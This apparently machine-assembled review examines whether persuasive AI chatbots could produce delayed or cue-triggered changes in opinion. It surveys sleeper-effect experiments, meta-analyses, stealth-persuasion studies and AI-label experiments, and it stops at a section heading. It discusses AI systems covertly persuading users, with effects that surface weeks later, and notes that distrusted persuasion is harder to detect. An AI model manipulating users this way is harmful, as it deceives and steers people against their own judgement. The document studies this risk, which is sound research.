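# Delayed and conditional persuasion effects as a risk from persuasive AI

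## What a dormant attitude or a triggered response would be

Delayed and conditional persuasion effects are changes in what people think or do that appear some time after a message, or only in particular circumstances. The concern about persuasive AI is that a chatbot could produce these effects on purpose, so that a conversation that seems to have changed nothing still affects a vote or a purchase weeks later. This concern combines three claims, each of which has a harmless example in everyday life.

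Persuasion can have a delayed effect. A woman reads a glowing restaurant review, notices that the owner's brother wrote it, and dismisses it. A month later she has forgotten who wrote it and suggests the restaurant to a friend. A response can also depend on a cue. A man decides to ask about a flu vaccination the next time he passes the pharmacy, gives it no thought for days, then sees the shop sign and goes in. Persuasion can also make someone resist a later correction. A man hears from a colleague that the local paper will soon attack a school with wrong figures, so he shrugs off the article when it comes out, even though its figures are correct.

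A dormant attitude, the supposed cause of a delayed effect, is an evaluation that a message leaves in someone but that they express only later. A triggered response is an action or judgement that an earlier influence leads a person to produce when a particular cue appears later. Resistance to correction is somewhat like a triggered response in which the correction is the cue, except that the outcome is the person not changing their mind. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, the fact that people keep to their own plans does not show that an argument they rejected can persuade them later.

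AI makes these claims more important partly because conversation has become cheap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that the computing for one persuasive conversation costs about $0.05. Advertising to find people willing to talk raises the total to $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per vote, compared with about $100 per vote for ordinary campaigning. This estimate assumes that people who arrive through an advertisement respond as strongly as paid survey participants. The conversations are also long for political messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants could stop after two turns, but conversations with a persuading model averaged seven turns and nine minutes. They moved opinion 41 to 52% more than a static AI-written message did.

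Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that most experiments use a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas an everyday assistant is familiar, often draws on earlier exchanges and can return to a subject over weeks. Familiarity may matter more than tailoring. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed came more from repeated exposure than from personalisation, though these are feelings about an assistant, not changes of opinion. None of this is a reason to expect influence to lie dormant, but one assistant could supply both the original message and the later cue, which would make a delayed effect hard to tell from the effect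 of a second message.

### Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour

A message can change a person's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and a study may measure only one of these. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that cycling to work takes twenty minutes. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation, such as that cycling to work is good, and studies usually measure it with a rating scale. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) defines an intention as a self-instruction or decision to act, such as "I will cycle on Monday". Behaviour is what the person actually does, such as cycling to work that Monday.

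A change at one step may not lead to a change at the next. Someone can accept that the ride is short and still dislike cycling because of the rain. Someone who likes cycling may never decide to do it, and someone who has decided may still drive on Monday out of habit.

Psychologists express the size of such changes as a standardised difference, d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Conner and Norman describe a review of 87 interventions that had succeeded in changing attitudes, by 0.47 on average, and that changed behaviour by 0.38. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed intentions by 0.66 and found that behaviour changed by only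 0.36, a larger drop than the one between attitudes and behaviour. Behaviour changed more in experiments with follow-ups of up to eleven and a half weeks than in those with longer ones. A dormant effect would produce the opposite pattern, although experiments with short and long follow-ups may well differ in other ways.

Behaviour can also change without a matching change in attitude. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge some of them to sign real petitions. The versions of the conversation that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signatures gained was 0.05 across fifteen versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. So few data points cannot establish that the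 true correlation is zero, but conversations full of information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. They raised signing by 16 percentage points (for example, from 20% of people to 36%), against about 20 for the other strategies. Attitude scores alone therefore cannot show whether people will act later, whether or not the scores have changed.

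### Four tests

Four tests separate a dormant attitude or a triggered response from more ordinary kinds of influence:

1. Delay or condition: the effect is larger later than it was at first, or it appears only when the cue does.
2. Control: the effect exceeds the change over the same period among comparable people who never received the message.
3. Replication: the effect turns up again in large studies whose authors fixed their analysis in advance.
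4. Unwanted direction: the effect moves people towards something they did not already want.

Researchers need at least two measurements after the message to show a delayed effect, and four groups to show a conditional one. Suppose half the participants have a persuasive conversation and, weeks later, half of each group sees a party logo. If 30% of the people who had the conversation and saw the logo sign a petition, compared with 10% in each of the other three groups, then the conversation made people responsive to the logo. If 30% of those who saw only the logo also sign, then the logo had the same effect without the conversation. Researchers can test resistance to correction the same way, by replacing the logo with a correction and checking whether it changes people's views less if they had the earlier conversation.

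The control test needs a randomised control group, which means that people are assigned at random to receive the message or not. People who choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't, and everyone's views drift with the news. Under random assignment, the groups differ, on average, only in whether they received the message, so subtracting the control group's change in views from the other group's change leaves the effect of the message.

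Researchers report persuasion effects in standard deviations (d) or in percentage points, and no fixed formula converts one to the other. Velez and colleagues give both for two kinds of persuasion about universal basic income. One conversation of overt persuasion, in which the chatbot openly argued a position, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. It moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points towards the chatbot's side. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, which slips the argument into ordinary use, moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and support for the payment by 1 percentage point. The overt effect is about ten times larger in standard deviations and about twenty times larger in percentage points, because the percentage changes only when someone switches between supporting and not supporting the payment.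 Both ratios are rough, as the confidence interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

Replication matters because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, a tendency known as publication bias. Small samples make this bias worse because only a large estimate, often inflated by chance, reaches statistical significance in a small study. Small samples are a problem in research on the sleeper effect, a delayed gain in the persuasive effect of a message that people had some reason to reject. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled that research in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found that the typical group receiving such a message had 27 people. A simple comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, each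 group needs roughly 390 people.

The other safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers deposit their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. It is especially useful here because a study with several follow-up dates, scales and subgroups offers many chances to find a late rise somewhere.

Some participants also never return for the follow-up. If people annoyed by a message drop out more often than others, those who remain will look more persuaded than the original group was, and the effect will seem to have grown. Researchers can check for this by comparing return rates between groups. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 924 of 1,104 Democrats returned a week after a five-minute chat, and the rate did not differ between those who had discussed Republican thinking and those who had discussed cats and dogs. *AI out-persuades expert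 humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also compares return rates, then repeats the analysis with extra weight on returners who resemble the dropouts, and again under unfavourable assumptions about how the dropouts would have answered.

The unwanted-direction test is needed because a calendar alert, which produces a cue-dependent action, would pass the other three. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on attitudes occurred mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the effects on signing occurred mostly among people who already did. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, the AI was largely getting sympathisers to act. That could matter a good deal in an election, but it is a weaker power than making people act against their own wishes.

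### Patterns over time

Most studies that follow up with their participants test whether an effect persists, and persistence is common. Dormancy is a stronger claim because the effect has to grow from little or nothing. The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers for average agreement with a message, on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreement in the control group rises by 4 points because of an event in the news.

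| Pattern | Before | Right after | Six weeks later | Gap from control, right after | Gap from control, six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message (control group) | 50 | 50 | 54 | – | – |
| Decay | 50 | 66 | 58 | 16 | 4 |
| Persistence | 50 | 54 | 58 | 4 | 4 |
| Relative sleeper effect | 50 | 56 | 58 | 6 | 4 |
| Absolute sleeper effect | 50 | 50 | 58 | 0 | 4 |

The two sleeper rows describe a message that came with a discounting cue, which is information that leads people to reject the message at first, such as an untrustworthy source or a disclaimer. (The name "sleeper effect" comes from a study of an American army film in the Second World War.) In the absolute sleeper effect, agreement rises by 8 points after the message, twice the rise in the control group. In the relative sleeper effect, agreement rises by 2 points, less than in the control group, so the message's lead over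 the control group shrinks by 2 points. This counts as a sleeper effect only because a trusted message loses more of its lead, as in the decay row, where the lead shrinks by 12 points.

A study that measures agreement before the message and again six weeks later, with no control group, would record a rise from 50 to 58 in all four message rows and could not tell them apart. It would also report twice the true effect, since half of the rise is drift. An extra measurement right after the message would help only partly, because persistence would look like growth from 54 to 58 and the relative sleeper effect like growth from 56 to 58. Researchers need the gap from the control group to see that the message gained influence only in the absolute sleeper effect.

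A message that backfires can mislead in another way. Suppose agreement falls to 44 right after the message and then recovers to 54, level with the control group. That 10-point rise is larger than any in the table, but the message has persuaded nobody. Kumkale and Albarracín call this a nonpersisting boomerang effect. To rule it out, they require agreement with the discounted message to start no lower than in the control group.

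Most results from real AI studies resemble the decay row, where the retained share (the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect) is 25%. The retained share was 36 to 42% after one month in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and 14% after a median of ten months in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats lost most of their added warmth towards Republicans within a week. But *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a trial with 400 people in which the gain in humility was almost unchanged after fourteen days. All of these effects were visible from the start, so none had been dormant.

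Authors sometimes describe a lasting effect as a growing one. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient, and 47 returned two weeks later. The abstract describes an effect of increasing strength, but the ratings right after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly in either direction. On the study's index of overall movement, the scenarios that the chatbot had argued about nearly doubled, from 0.087 to 0.158. The control scenarios also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

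Control groups also change how the older sleeper-effect literature should be interpreted. Across 72 data sets, Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement with discounted messages rose over time by d = 0.08. Fewer than half of the data sets included people who had received no message, but agreement in those groups also rose by 0.08. The average delayed rise was therefore a relative sleeper effect, no bigger than ordinary drift. Any absolute effect would have to come from particular conditions within those experiments.

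## Laboratory experiments on the sleeper effect

Sleeper effect experiments are the closest to a direct test of whether a dormant attitude can exist. Participants read or hear a message along with a reason to reject it, then give their opinion immediately and again days or weeks later. If the reason loses its influence before the message does, agreement should rise between the two measurements without further persuasion.

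### The army film and the first follow-ups

The idea of a sleeper effect came from research on the US Army's *Why We Fight* films. In *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield questioned soldiers either five days or nine weeks after a film and compared them with soldiers who had not seen it. On some opinions, viewers and non-viewers differed more after nine weeks than after five days, and the researchers called this the sleeper effect. They suggested that soldiers had at first suspected the film of being propaganda, and had later remembered its content but forgotten its source.

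This explanation was a guess, because there was only one source and nobody had varied how much the soldiers trusted it. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) later pointed out in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* that the finding rested on a subset of the opinion questions, and that the 1949 book gave no rule for telling in advance which questions should show a delayed rise. In a long questionnaire, some questions will show one by chance.

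Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, varied the named source of otherwise identical articles. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher, which was a trusted source for some students and a distrusted one for others. The submarine article, for example, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, right after reading and four weeks later.

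Right after reading, students' opinions had moved towards the article in a net 23% of cases when they trusted the source and 7% when they did not. They learned about the same amount either way, averaging 3.4 out of four quiz questions right with trusted sources and 3.3 with distrusted ones. Over the next four weeks, agreement with the trusted articles fell and agreement with the distrusted ones rose slightly. Kumkale and Albarracín put the rise at between d = 0.13 and d = 0.32 across the four topics, with none clearly different from zero. Only 61 students attended all three sessions. The study also had no group that read nothing, so ordinary drift in opinion could account for the whole rise.

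If agreement rises over time because people stop connecting a message with its source, reminding them of the source should undo the rise. Kelman and Hovland (1953), in *Reinstatement of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change*, reminded some participants of the distrusted speaker just before the delayed questionnaire. According to Kumkale and Albarracín's figures, agreement fell by 0.21 with the reminder and rose by 0.11 without it. Both changes are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. In a 1972 dissertation, Weber made the source hard to forget by naming it 22 times in the message instead of twice. The number of mentions made no difference after three weeks, but after seven weeks agreement had fallen by 0.76 with 22 mentions and had hardly changed with two.

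### Null results and a procedure that worked

In the early 1970s, about three quarters of the recent social psychology textbooks on Gillig and Greenwald's shelves presented the sleeper effect as established. They had planned to use the effect to study how long people go on rejecting a message, but they could not produce it. Their students watched videotaped talks against penicillin, against annual medical check-ups or in favour of large daily doses of vitamin C. In the distrusted versions, they learned that the speaker was a "nature therapist" or, in later rounds, that the content was not necessarily factual. The students answered the same opinion questions again ten to fourteen days later.

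Seven attempts with 656 people produced no sleeper effect. The series had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale, so the null result is evidence against all but a small effect. Agreement with the vitamin C talk did rise, but only because the talk had backfired, a case of the nonpersisting boomerang effect. Students who heard it were at first less favourable than students who had not, and they were still less favourable at the end.

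Gillig and Greenwald then reviewed the earlier papers and found that none had reported a statistically significant rise in agreement after a message from a distrusted source. Researchers had usually reported a relative sleeper effect, which can be significant simply because the trusted message's effect fades. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in *The Sleeper Effect*, had just reviewed the same literature and concluded that the effect appeared only in restrictive designs, among subgroups divided by personality.

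Gruder, Cook and colleagues (1978), in *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect*, responded that a fair test has to meet four conditions. The message must be persuasive on its own, and the discounting cue must completely cancel that persuasion. People must then stop associating the cue with the message, and they must do so while the message still has some persuasive force. An experiment with a weak message, or with a cue that did not fully cancel it, could not have shown an absolute sleeper effect, regardless of how memory works.

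They then built an experiment to meet the conditions. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. In some versions the article contained phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", which tend to provoke readers into resisting. In some, an editor's note after the article declared its conclusion false. The students rated how trustworthy the source was before giving their own opinion. Kumkale and Albarracín list the results for five versions of the cue, all in standard deviations:

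| Reason to reject the article | Lead over people who read no article, at first | Later rise in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Note calling the conclusion false | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Pressuring phrases only | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Note repeating the conclusion and calling it wrong | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Pressuring phrases plus the note that repeats the conclusion | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Pressuring phrases plus the note that does not repeat it | 0.07 | 0.44 |

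Agreement rose most where the cue had cancelled nearly all of the article's initial effect, as the four conditions require. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, however, because a group that happens to score low on the first questionnaire will seem both to have been strongly affected by the cue and to have risen more in agreement later. The procedure also failed with a second article, about turning at red traffic lights, for which agreement did not change. But that article had kept an initial lead of 0.33 despite the cue, so the second condition was not met.

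*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports the longest series of tests, with 17 experiments. The first 16, with 478 people, took place at computer terminals. Participants read a rapid sequence of short messages about consumer products or public policy and answered each opinion question up to 20 screens after the message. The delays in these 16 experiments therefore lasted only minutes, which limits what they can show about delays of weeks.

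In the first four experiments, the distrusted source, usually the product's manufacturer, appeared above the message, and agreement never rose. Later experiments occasionally produced significant rises, each of which would have looked like a discovery if published alone, but they did not replicate. Naming the source two screens after the message produced a clear rise in Experiment 7 but almost none in Experiment 12, a near-exact repeat. Experiment 10 showed a rise when the source was named first, but Experiment 11 did not reproduce it.

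The researchers next tried to produce the effect deliberately. When participants had to write down the best argument in each message, the message became more persuasive but the source stopped mattering, so there was no discounting to wear off. Asking participants to rate the source as well restored the discounting. Agreement then rose over time in Experiment 14, but the rise was of borderline significance and became clearly significant only after the researchers left out three weak messages. In Experiment 16, agreement rose over the shorter delays and then fell again.

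Pooled across the computer experiments, the rise was 0.065 in the thirteen tests where the cue came after the message, which is very small but reliably above zero. It was −0.016 in the thirteen tests where the cue came before or alongside the message. These figures measure the trend over time relative to its own variability, so they are not directly comparable with the other values of d here.

Experiment 17 is the most valuable of the series because it repeated the four-day-week procedure with a real delay. Pratkanis and colleagues recruited 400 students and reached 294 of them by telephone six weeks later, in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. When the editor's note came after the article, students at first agreed with the article no more than students who had read nothing about the four-day week, but six weeks later they agreed significantly more. With a 300-word version of the article,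 the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. When the note came before the article, it did not cancel the article's initial effect, and agreement then fell slightly. Students who read the article without any note were the most persuaded at first, but much of that effect faded over the six weeks.

So a second research group obtained the effect with the same article, a no-message control group and a long delay. Many findings of that period lack such a replication. However, the experiment did not clearly meet the fourth of the 1978 conditions, because by the sixth week the effect of the article without a note had faded so much that it was not clearly large enough to leave room for a sleeper effect. Pratkanis and colleagues attributed this to imprecise measurement, and the margin of error is wide enough for that explanation to be possible.

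### Three accounts of the delay

Researchers have explained the delayed rise in three ways, all of which involve memory. The first was that people forget the cue. A reader who no longer remembers that *Pravda* published the article no longer has that reason to doubt it. Hovland and Weiss abandoned this explanation when most of their students could still name the sources after four weeks.

They replaced it with dissociation, in which people keep both memories but lose the connection between them. The student could still name *Pravda* as the source of the submarine article if asked, but would think of the arguments and not of *Pravda* when asked about submarines. Dissociation fits the apparent effect of Kelman and Hovland's reminder.

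Pratkanis and colleagues proposed an explanation called differential decay, in which the cue works like a second message that pushes opinion the other way. The influence of both the message and the cue weakens with time, and a sleeper effect appears when the two start out about equal and the cue's influence weakens faster. This doesn't require forgetting, because a person may remember the whole episode while its influence on their opinion fades. Pratkanis and colleagues drew on an experiment by Miller and Campbell (1959), in which people received two opposing messages one after the other. The second message had more influence immediately, and the first had more influence later.

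The timing of the cue is the main evidence for differential decay over dissociation. If links between memories simply weaken, it should not matter whether the cue comes before or after the message, but it does. This evidence is not decisive, however. Pratkanis and colleagues acknowledge that dissociation could be adjusted to fit by supposing that a cue attaches less firmly when it comes after the message. A cue that comes first can also fail to produce a sleeper effect for reasons unrelated to decay. Forewarned readers may argue with the message as they read, or may find the arguments good and disregard the warning. In Experiment 17, the early note left the article partly persuasive from the start, so agreement had less room to rise.

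Measures of memory have not settled the matter either. In Experiment 17, only 8% of the students could recall the content of the editor's note after six weeks, which fits the original forgetting account. Kumkale and Albarracín found eleven data sets that recorded how many people remembered the cue, and agreement rose more in those where fewer people remembered it. They also argue that Hovland and Weiss abandoned the forgetting account too quickly, since the recall figures combined topics that showed a rise in agreement with topics that did not. But nearly all the studies that tested memory of the cue asked people to recall it unaided. Someone who cannot recall the editor's note may still recognise it when shown it, so unaided recall cannot distinguish a lost memory from one that is hard to reach. The evidence supports the general idea that the cue loses its influence sooner than the message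 does, but it does not show which of the three processes is responsible.

### The 2004 meta-analysis

Kumkale and Albarracín's 72 data sets came from 24 reports published or written between 1951 and 2003. University students made up 88% of the samples, and 89% of the data sets came from the United States. On average, the first delayed measurement came 18 days after the message. The table gives the average change in agreement between the two measurements.

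| What people received | Change in agreement (d) | 95% confidence interval | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with a trusted source | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 | 47 |
| Message with no cue | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 | 17 |
| Message with a discounting cue | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 72 |
| No message | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 | 13 |

The conclusion that the average rise is no bigger than drift depends on the last row, which comes from only 425 people and has a wide interval. Another comparison in the same paper gives the effect slightly more support. People who got a discounted message agreed more than people who got no message, by 0.19 right after the message and by 0.30 later. These two figures come from partly different sets of experiments, and their intervals overlap, so the increase may mean nothing. It does suggest that "no bigger than drift" is a best estimate with a fair amount of uncertainty.

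The average also conceals large differences between experiments. Kumkale and Albarracín sorted the data sets by whether the cue came before or after the message, and by three signs that readers were able and motivated to think about it:

| | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message presented once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic of little consequence to readers | −0.01 | 0.09 |
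| Topic of direct consequence to readers | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Readers knew little or a moderate amount | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Readers knew a lot | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Agreement rose by about 0.25 when the cue came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about it. Kumkale and Albarracín conclude that these are the conditions for an absolute sleeper effect. This makes sense because an attentive reader takes in the arguments and starts to form an opinion before the cue cancels it.

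### How much weight the 0.25 can bear

The 0.25 rise includes drift. Kumkale and Albarracín formally compared it with the results for people who received no message and found a difference of 0.16, with a standard error of 0.08. That is compatible with anything from about zero to 0.3, so the part of the rise caused by the message could be negligible or moderately large.

The estimate also depends heavily on one article. Ten data sets had a late cue and a topic of direct consequence to readers. Eight of them used the article against the four-day working week, either in the original experiments of Gruder and colleagues or in the replication by Pratkanis and colleagues. The ninth used the traffic-light article and showed no change, and the tenth was an unpublished experiment by Kumkale and Albarracín. The data sets with a repeated message and a late cue were almost the same ones, so the similar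 figures of 0.24 and 0.26 in the table are not independent confirmation of each other. Kumkale and Albarracín found that their conclusions held without the experiments of Pratkanis and colleagues, but that check still included all seven data sets from 1978. Much of the finding may therefore be specific to the four-day-week article and not apply to attentive readers in general.

Other studies provide only weak evidence that careful readers show the sleeper effect, because their samples were small. Mazursky and Schul (1988) found a rise of 0.59 among people who had imagined themselves driving an advertised car, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.16. Priester and colleagues (1999) found a rise of 0.61 among people who enjoy thinking hard, with an interval from −0.11 to 1.34. Both results fit the idea, but both are also compatible with almost no effect. Kumkale and Albarracín plotted all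 the results by sample size and saw no sign that studies with disappointing results were missing. This is somewhat reassuring, although such a plot cannot show whether researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one.

Kumkale and Albarracín were testing an earlier prediction, not just searching for a subgroup in which the effect appeared. Petty and Cacioppo had predicted in 1986 that the effect would need both a late cue and a thoughtful reader. But the successful experiments with the four-day-week article were already eight years old by then, so they already knew much of the evidence that later confirmed their prediction. Kumkale and Albarracín presented their other comparisons as exploratory. They tested six further features of the experiments, correcting for the number of tests, and only the type of cue made a difference.

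That last comparison is exploratory but important. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer and by only 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy source. Part of this gap is due to timing, since disclaimers always came after the message. But even when an untrustworthy source was named after the message, agreement rose by only 0.09, with an interval that includes zero. The evidence is therefore weakest for the popular version of the sleeper effect, in which people forget that a liar told them something and come to believe it.

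Agreement with the four-day-week article probably rose after a delay, since two research groups, both using control groups, found the increase six weeks later. A reasonable guess is that the true effect under favourable conditions is 0.1 to 0.2 beyond drift. It is not known whether most other messages would produce it.

### Weak arguments from a trusted source

Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, pointed out that people may reject a message because its arguments are weak, as well as because they distrust its source. Someone may find an eminent professor's talk unconvincing because of its weak arguments, but later remember the professor better than the arguments. Agreement would then rise because the arguments had faded from memory, which is the reverse of the usual sleeper effect.

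Albarracín and colleagues' first two experiments used an invented student party with two advertisements, one for its policies and one for its candidates. Some students saw strong policies from unimpressive candidates, and others saw weak policies (such as cameras showing the queue at the registrar's office) from impressive ones. The researchers steered students' attention towards either the policies or the candidates. About 45 minutes later, opinions had moved towards whichever feature the students had concentrated on. In the first experiment, with 215 students, support for the party with weak policies rose by 0.40 points on an eleven-point scale among those who concentrated on its impressive candidates and fell by 0.26 among those who concentrated on its policies.

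The order of tasks in the first experiment weakens its evidence for a sleeper effect. Students gave their first opinion, then answered twelve questions about either the policies or the candidates and recalled as much as they could about them. Dwelling on a party's good or bad points may itself change opinions, so this exercise, rather than the passage of time, could have caused the rise. In the second experiment, students did the exercise before giving their first opinion. Opinions of a party with weak policies and impressive candidates still rose by 0.50 points, but each group had only 17 to 20 students.

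The third experiment is the best designed of the three. Albarracín and colleagues gave Turkish students weak arguments for joining the European Union, such as the claim that membership would improve fish labelling, and attributed them to a well-qualified professor. Forty students rated the professor's expertise before giving their opinion, 42 gave their opinion without doing so, and 62 received no message. A week later, support had risen by 0.44 points in the first group and had barely changed in the other two. The first group's lead over the no-message group grew from 0.75 to 1.28 points, an increase of roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

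This is a delayed gain measured against a control group, and it is about the size expected from the meta-analysis. Most of the eventual lead was already present on the first day, though not yet statistically significant, so the message was not dormant at first. The key group had 40 people, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, delayed gains could occur in more circumstances, because a persuader would need only a good reputation and an audience that pays attention to it.

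In a master's thesis, *Reviving the Sleeper Effect*, Riffat (2024) recruited 200 people online and varied the source's credibility, the position of the cue and whether people read the message once or twice. Agreement did not change over the following week, but Riffat attributes this to how the study standardised attitude scores. Rescaling each set of scores to the same average removes any overall rise or fall, so the null result is little evidence for or against the sleeper effect. People who read the message once were more persuaded than people who read it twice, contrary to what Riffat expected. The literature still seems to lack a large preregistered experiment with a late cue, several different messages and a no-message control group.

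### A worked example of differential decay

Some simple arithmetic shows what a persuader could gain from a sleeper effect if differential decay is correct. Suppose a message raises agreement by 0.40 standard deviations and has a half-life of six weeks, meaning that its effect halves every six weeks. A discounting cue lowers agreement by 0.40 at the same moment and has a half-life of one week. After *t* weeks, the net effect is

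0.40 × 2^(−*t*/6) − 0.40 × 2^(−*t*)

| Weeks after the message | Message alone | Effect of the cue | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

In the example, the net effect starts at zero, peaks at 0.23 just after the third week, and then declines along with the message's effect. The effects of the message and the cue both fade throughout, and agreement rises only because the cue's effect fades faster.

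These numbers are invented but realistic. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which trusted sources were more persuasive than distrusted ones by 0.35 to 0.42 immediately after a message. In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, a message without a discounting cue was more persuasive than no message by 0.56 at first and 0.34 later, while adding a cue reduced persuasion by 0.31 at first and 0.02 later. If 18 days had passed between the two measurements, the message's effect would have a half-life of about three and a half weeks and the cue's effect a half-life of less than a week. The estimate for the cue is especially rough, since a half-life of up to twelve days would also fit the data.

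The example may also explain why Kumkale and Albarracín found no difference between experiments with shorter and longer delays. The net effect stays between 0.19 and 0.23 from the second week to the sixth, so most experiments would have measured an effect of similar size. A follow-up after several months should find a much smaller effect.

In every row, the net effect is no larger than the effect of the message alone. This holds for any numbers, because the net effect is the message's remaining effect minus the cue's remaining effect. As long as the cue has any influence, the discounted message has a smaller effect than the message alone. If an election were one week away, distrust would reduce the effect by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.16. If it were twelve weeks away, distrust would barely reduce the effect, but it would not increase it either.

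A discounted message could become more persuasive than a plain one only if the cue changed how people processed the message. Kumkale and Albarracín consider this possible, because a conflict between good arguments and a bad source may make readers think harder, and opinions formed through careful thought tend to last. Their averages show no sign of such a reversal. The discounted message was less persuasive than the plain one by 0.31 at first and by 0.02 later.

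A persuader who can choose would therefore do better to be trusted. The only advantage of being distrusted is that the persuasion is harder to detect. In the example, a researcher who measured opinions straight after the message would conclude that it had no effect, but three weeks later the same people would have moved by 0.23. The sleeper effect matters more when persuaders have no choice, such as when a regulator requires a disclaimer, because the disclaimer's protection may wear off before the message's influence does. Whether a label saying that an AI wrote a message works as a discounting cue is a separate question.

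## Experiments on forgotten sources, repeated claims and AI labels

A label that names an AI as the author could serve as a discounting cue on an AI-written message. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). If people discounted labelled messages and later forgot the label, this rule would protect them only for a while.

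### Whether an AI label makes people discount a message

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this rise by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval of about two points either way, so the label could have reduced the effect by at most about a fifth. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

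Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that AI labels made no detectable difference to persuasion in conversation. Their chatbot argued for one of 60 policies with each of 1,500 British adults, some of whom saw a card and a permanent banner identifying it as AI. Support rose by 13.1 points with the label and by 12.6 without it, and the analysis ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points. At least 98% of people in every group knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, so the label gave them no new information. That does not explain the result for Gallegos and colleagues' written messages, because only 31% of their unlabelled readers thought that an AI was the author, and readers who learned it from the label were just as persuaded.

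Experiments in which a chatbot argues against a conspiracy theory have given conflicting results on whether it is less persuasive when people think it is an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The chatbot weakened beliefs about equally in both groups, although only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people who distrusted COVID-19 vaccines. Participants' confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when they thought their partner was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person.

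Those 6 points are the best evidence that an AI label can suppress persuasion, but there are other possible explanations. The experiment had no unlabelled conversation, so the human label may have added credibility rather than the AI label reducing it. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more trusting participants in the human-label group.

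### Lower credibility without less persuasion

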